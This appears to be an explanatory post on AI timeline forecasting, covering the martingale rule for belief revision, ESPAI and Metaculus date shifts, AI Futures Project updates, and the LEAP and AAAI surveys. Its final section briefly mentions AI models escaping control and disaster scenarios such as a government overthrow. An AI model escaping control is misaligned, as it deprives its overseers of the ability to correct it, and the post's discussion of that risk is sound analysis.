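If AI passes, her probability of HLMI by 2047 should rise to (1/3 × 0.6) / 0.4, which is 50%. If AI fails, it should fall to (1/3 × 0.4) / 0.6, or about 22%. Before the test, the average of her possible future probabilities is

(0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 22.2%) = 33.3%

which is her probability today. The same holds for any event H and any evidence E:

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E) = P(H)

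Each product on the left is the probability that H is true and the evidence turns out that way, and together they cover every case in which H is true. Mathematicians call a series of probabilities with this property a martingale.

The forecaster can still think one direction more likely than the other. Here a fall is more likely than a rise, but it would be smaller, so the two balance. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that, under this rule, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

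The rule applies to what the forecaster herself can expect. A colleague who knows that she last tried a language model in 2021 may be able to predict her next revision quite well. The rule also applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as HLMI by 2047. The year in which her forecast reaches 50% can still drift in a direction she knows in advance, for example as time passes.

### What a run of revisions can show

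*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of rationality that doesn't require anyone to judge what the news meant. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is greatest when p is 50%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. In the example above, both are about 0.0185.

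People who change their minds a lot without becoming more certain are revising too much. Augenblick and Rabin studied the probabilities that more than 3,000 forecasters gave for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that they moved on average 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In sports betting markets, the movement was close to what the fall in uncertainty justified.

ESPAI's series is much too short for this test. The estimated probability of HLMI by 2047 rose from about 33% to 50% between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a movement of 0.03. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only for data with a total movement of at least 3, or about a hundred such revisions. One also needs to know how uncertain the forecaster was at each forecast, because Augenblick and Rabin prove that any list of expected dates alone could be likely for some rational forecaster.

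Their test mainly detects a habit of drifting back towards 50%, and they note that other tests are better at detecting drift in one direction. They also give an example of rational one-way drift. A politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe, and he has an even chance of making one in each of the three remaining weeks. An observer starts by giving him a 1/8 chance of winning. If each week passes without a gaffe, she correctly raises it to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1.

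Carlsmith suggests that people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should generally expect to worry less as evidence comes in, and that growing steadily more worried is therefore a warning sign. It is only a warning sign because, as the politician's case shows, a rational observer will sometimes see an unlikely event become steadily more likely. ESPAI has only three revisions of the HLMI date. If each had been equally likely to move the date earlier or later, all three would have moved it in the same direction one time in four.

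### An unchanged date can hide a changed belief

The forecast date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2059 or 2060 in the 2022 round. This change of one or two years may understate the revision, because the 2022 respondents also knew that six more years had passed without HLMI.

A forecaster in 2016 who gave HLMI a constant yearly chance and a 45-year horizon would put that chance at about 1.5%. If by 2022 she had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived, she would still expect 1.5% a year, so her horizon would still be 45 years and her date would be 2067. The 2022 survey's date was 2059, eight years earlier, which implies a yearly chance of about 1.9%. On this reading, the group had become more optimistic about AI progress even though its date hardly moved.

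The same baseline can be set beside each later round:

| Round | Date expected if only time had passed | Date in the survey | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2067 | 2059 | 8 years earlier |
| 2023 | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| 2024 | 2048 | 2042 | 6 years earlier |

The revisions add up to the full 27-year fall in the horizon. The largest is still between 2022 and 2023, but the change begins before ChatGPT's release. The FAOL forecast moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, but the delay is only 20 years relative to the baseline, because an unchanged horizon of 122 years would have given 2144 in 2022 and the survey gave 2164.

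A constant yearly chance is only one possible view, and the baseline depends heavily on the choice. Let F be the forecaster's 2016 curve, showing the probability that HLMI has arrived after a given number of years. After s years without HLMI, the new 50% point m, still counted from 2016, satisfies

F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

because she rules out the years that have passed and divides the remaining probability in half. All the forecasters below gave 2061 as their 50% date in 2016.

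| View in 2016 | Date in 2022 if only time had passed |
|---|---|
| HLMI will certainly come in 2061 | 2061 |
| The yearly chance starts near zero and rises (a gamma curve with shape 2) | 2062 |
| HLMI is equally likely in every year from 2016 to 2106 | 2064 |
| The yearly chance is constant | 2067 |
| There is a 40% chance that HLMI will never come, and otherwise the yearly chance is constant | 2086 |

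In the last case, each quiet year raises the probability of "never", which goes from 40% to 46% after six years. Her forecast date is now 25 years later, even though AI has developed in a way she thought likely.

The survey's 2016 forecast gave a 10% chance by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. A gamma curve through those two points gives a baseline of 2064 or 2065, so the revision by 2022 was probably closer to five years than eight. The true baseline could be later, since some respondents answered "never". Either way, the 2022 date is hard to read as a sign that researchers had learned nothing since 2016.

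### Whether to correct forecasts that were too slow

If researchers have repeatedly underestimated AI, a reader might move their latest date earlier. This is consistent with the martingale rule, because the reader may see a persistent error that the respondents don't.

Resolved forecasts give this view some support, at least for benchmarks since 2021. By the end of 2025, Todd had corrected his errors about the faster trend and the scale of benchmark scores, and he reports that his forecasts then became more accurate.

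But Todd corrected errors he could name, rather than moving a date because earlier dates had moved. The post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* takes issue with the cruder advice that people whose probability has risen slowly for years should notice the trend and jump to the end of it. As with the politician, a slow rise may be the correct response to the evidence.

A reader who applies a general correction also needs to know how large it should be, and past errors don't point to a consistent size. Levermore found that shortening all the predicted waits made the 2016 task forecasts less accurate. The 2022 forecasts needed a large correction, while a survey's forecasts for 2025 needed little correction on some benchmarks. In its review of those 2025 forecasts, Epoch AI doubts that forecasters as a whole should revise much because of their errors. Once forecasters have corrected their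 own forecasts, a reader who corrects them again will overshoot.

Others conclude from the same repeated errors that forecasters don't understand what drives AI progress. On this view, forecasters should rely less on detailed theories and more on base rates, such as how long other hard technical problems took to solve, and should give wider ranges.

A forecast can move earlier and widen at the same time. The table starts from ESPAI's latest horizon of 18 years and adds an invented range. It uses a lognormal curve, which is symmetrical on a logarithmic time scale.

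| Forecast | 50% date | 80% range of the wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 2042 | 6 to 54 years | 7% | 12% |
| Moved earlier by a third | 2036 | 4 to 36 years | 15% | 5% |
| Widened, same 50% date | 2042 | 3.6 to 90 years | 15% | 21% |

Moving the forecast earlier and widening it both double the estimated chance of HLMI within five years, so anyone mainly concerned with that period could accept either. Moving it earlier lowers the estimated chance of a long wait, while widening it raises that chance.

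### Dates that stalled or moved later

The Metaculus series is evidence against assuming that past revisions will continue. The community's date for general AI fell from 2041 to 2031 in the year to February 2024, but a year later it was still 2031. A reader who had expected another fall even half as large would have predicted 2026. The unchanged date still amounts to a small revision, because the horizon shrank from seven years to six. The last revision was a poor guide to the next, though this doesn't prove that 2031 is right.

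Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, so a correction that suits their forecasts might not suit those of ESPAI respondents.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates changed direction and moved later. When the group published its *AI 2027* scenario, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median from 2027 to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* acknowledged this in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the scenario's model and put the full automation of coding three to five years later, in large part because the team now expected less help from AI before that point.

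Four months later, the dates moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August 2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) described its dates as only slightly earlier and its authors as "somewhat more confident".

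*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that METR's report on Anthropic implied AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the group's most aggressive forecast. The authors now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

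A reader who extrapolated from the December 2025 revision would have moved the dates even later, just before the forecasts began moving earlier. That error and the growing confidence that preceded the surprise both support the advice to widen the range. But a very wide range, though it will probably contain the answer, gives very little help to anyone who has to plan for it. A commenter on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out that in January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, or 168 years, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165, or 137 years.

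It is better to correct an identifiable error in the forecast, such as expecting a trend to slow when it didn't, and to leave the date unchanged when the only evidence for moving it is that it has moved before.

### One record, several extrapolations

People who accept the same record of fast progress forecast dates decades apart. AI Futures expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel gave 2050 for AGI. Most researchers in a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubted that today's methods will lead to AGI.

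AAAI's president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 researchers from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and 475 AI researchers answered its survey, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 67% worked in academia.

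| Forecast | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development substantially |
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
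| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists: a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100, and a median of 2050 if it happens by then |
| AAAI survey, published March 2025 | Scaling up current approaches yields AGI, with no date given | 76% unlikely or very unlikely |

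On the same condition that AGI arrives before 2100, the LEAP experts' quartiles are 2039 and 2065, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Someone who gave the median answers would therefore put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would reach 50% in about 2057. The superforecasters' conditional median of 2047 likewise implies a 40% chance by that year. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance by 2048 under Metaculus's definition, according to 80,000 Hours, so superforecasters' estimates have probably moved earlier too.

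Differences in definition don't explain the gap between LEAP and AI Futures. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, yet AI Futures forecasts it much sooner. The LEAP question adds a price limit and a panel vote, which could delay the date, but hardly by thirty years.

The panel also answered six months before METR's report, but Kokotajlo already expected a superhuman AI researcher within a few years at that time. The two sides differ mostly in how they interpret the record.

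In response to LEAP's questions on METR's time horizon, experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026 but disagreed about when AI would reach eight hours. The first question asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, starting from 1.5 hours. The groups gave medians of 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. For the eight-hour mark, they gave 2030, 2028 and 2037. The experts thus expected the horizon to more than double in about eight months, then take roughly three years to double again.

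Panelists didn't all draw the same conclusion from recent progress either. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked them how important AI would be as a technology by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are level 7 and electricity is level 8. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Of all the experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

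Some people accept the benchmark trend but doubt that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Epoch AI found that survey respondents who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it says that people can forecast the same scores and still expect HLMI late, and that this accounts for much of the disagreement between Lifland and the company Mechanize.

Naam quantifies this doubt, estimating that the tasks AI completes with 80% success in real work take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant gap of that size wouldn't delay AI for long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubled every six months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about two and a half years. Naam's more important claim is that task length is growing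 more slowly in real work than on benchmarks, which would lengthen the delay every year.

AI Futures extrapolates from different data. One calculation extends the recent pace of progress in a straight line and reaches a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Another extends the productivity gains that staff report and gives mid-2028. The runs of its full model that match METR's estimate have a median of February 2027. These dates fall within about eighteen months of each other, but most of them rest on the same few observations from one company. After reading the same report, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

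The AAAI result is easier to reconcile with early dates than it looks, because the question was about a method and not a year. Take a researcher who gives scaling a 20% chance of leading to AGI, and who thinks that if it does, AGI will almost certainly (90%) arrive by 2042. If scaling fails, she gives some new method a 40% chance of getting there by the same year. Her total is

(0.2 × 90%) + (0.8 × 40%) = 50%

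so she can agree with the 76% and still give 2042, the same year as ESPAI's latest HLMI date. The Cybernews respondents, as a group, combined the two views in a similar way.

The Decoder lists the panel's reasons for doubt as poor long-term planning, an inability to learn continuously and the lack of a structured memory for past events. Those judgments predate most of the progress Todd scored, and some respondents may have changed their minds since. But a higher benchmark score counts against these objections only if the benchmark tests the abilities the panel found lacking.

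### From pace to danger

Agreement that AI has recently beaten expectations supports fairly modest conclusions. Near-term forecasts of benchmark scores should start from the faster recent trend, and a forecaster who had assumed a slowdown needs a new argument for it. Early arrival of HLMI also deserves more probability than it did in 2022, unless one thinks benchmarks are almost no evidence about HLMI. But the agreement doesn't explain how AI would get from high test scores to doing every task, and the steps between them account for most of the gap between 2027 and 2057.

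The probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI by some date is roughly the probability that such AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that its arrival leads to catastrophe. Two people may both see a 50% chance that it arrives by 2035. If one thinks its arrival has a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other thinks 40%, they will put the risk at 0.5% and 20%.

Real disagreements are far larger. The same forum commenter reports that in the XPT, the middle 90% of experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. Disagreement about dates can't plausibly explain that range, because even someone certain that advanced AI will arrive this century would estimate one in a million only if they thought it almost harmless.

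Views on pace and danger also don't have to change together. ESPAI respondents moved their HLMI date earlier in 2023 but grew no more worried. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed largely agreed that AI would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI research. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it would happen and what governments should do about it.

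The reaction to METR's report shows the same separation among people who are much more worried. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government. The magazine describes the view that an overthrow could come that soon as an outlier, and reports that even within the AI safety community, most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. METR measured how fast one company's models were improving, and its estimate does not include the probability that they will escape control.
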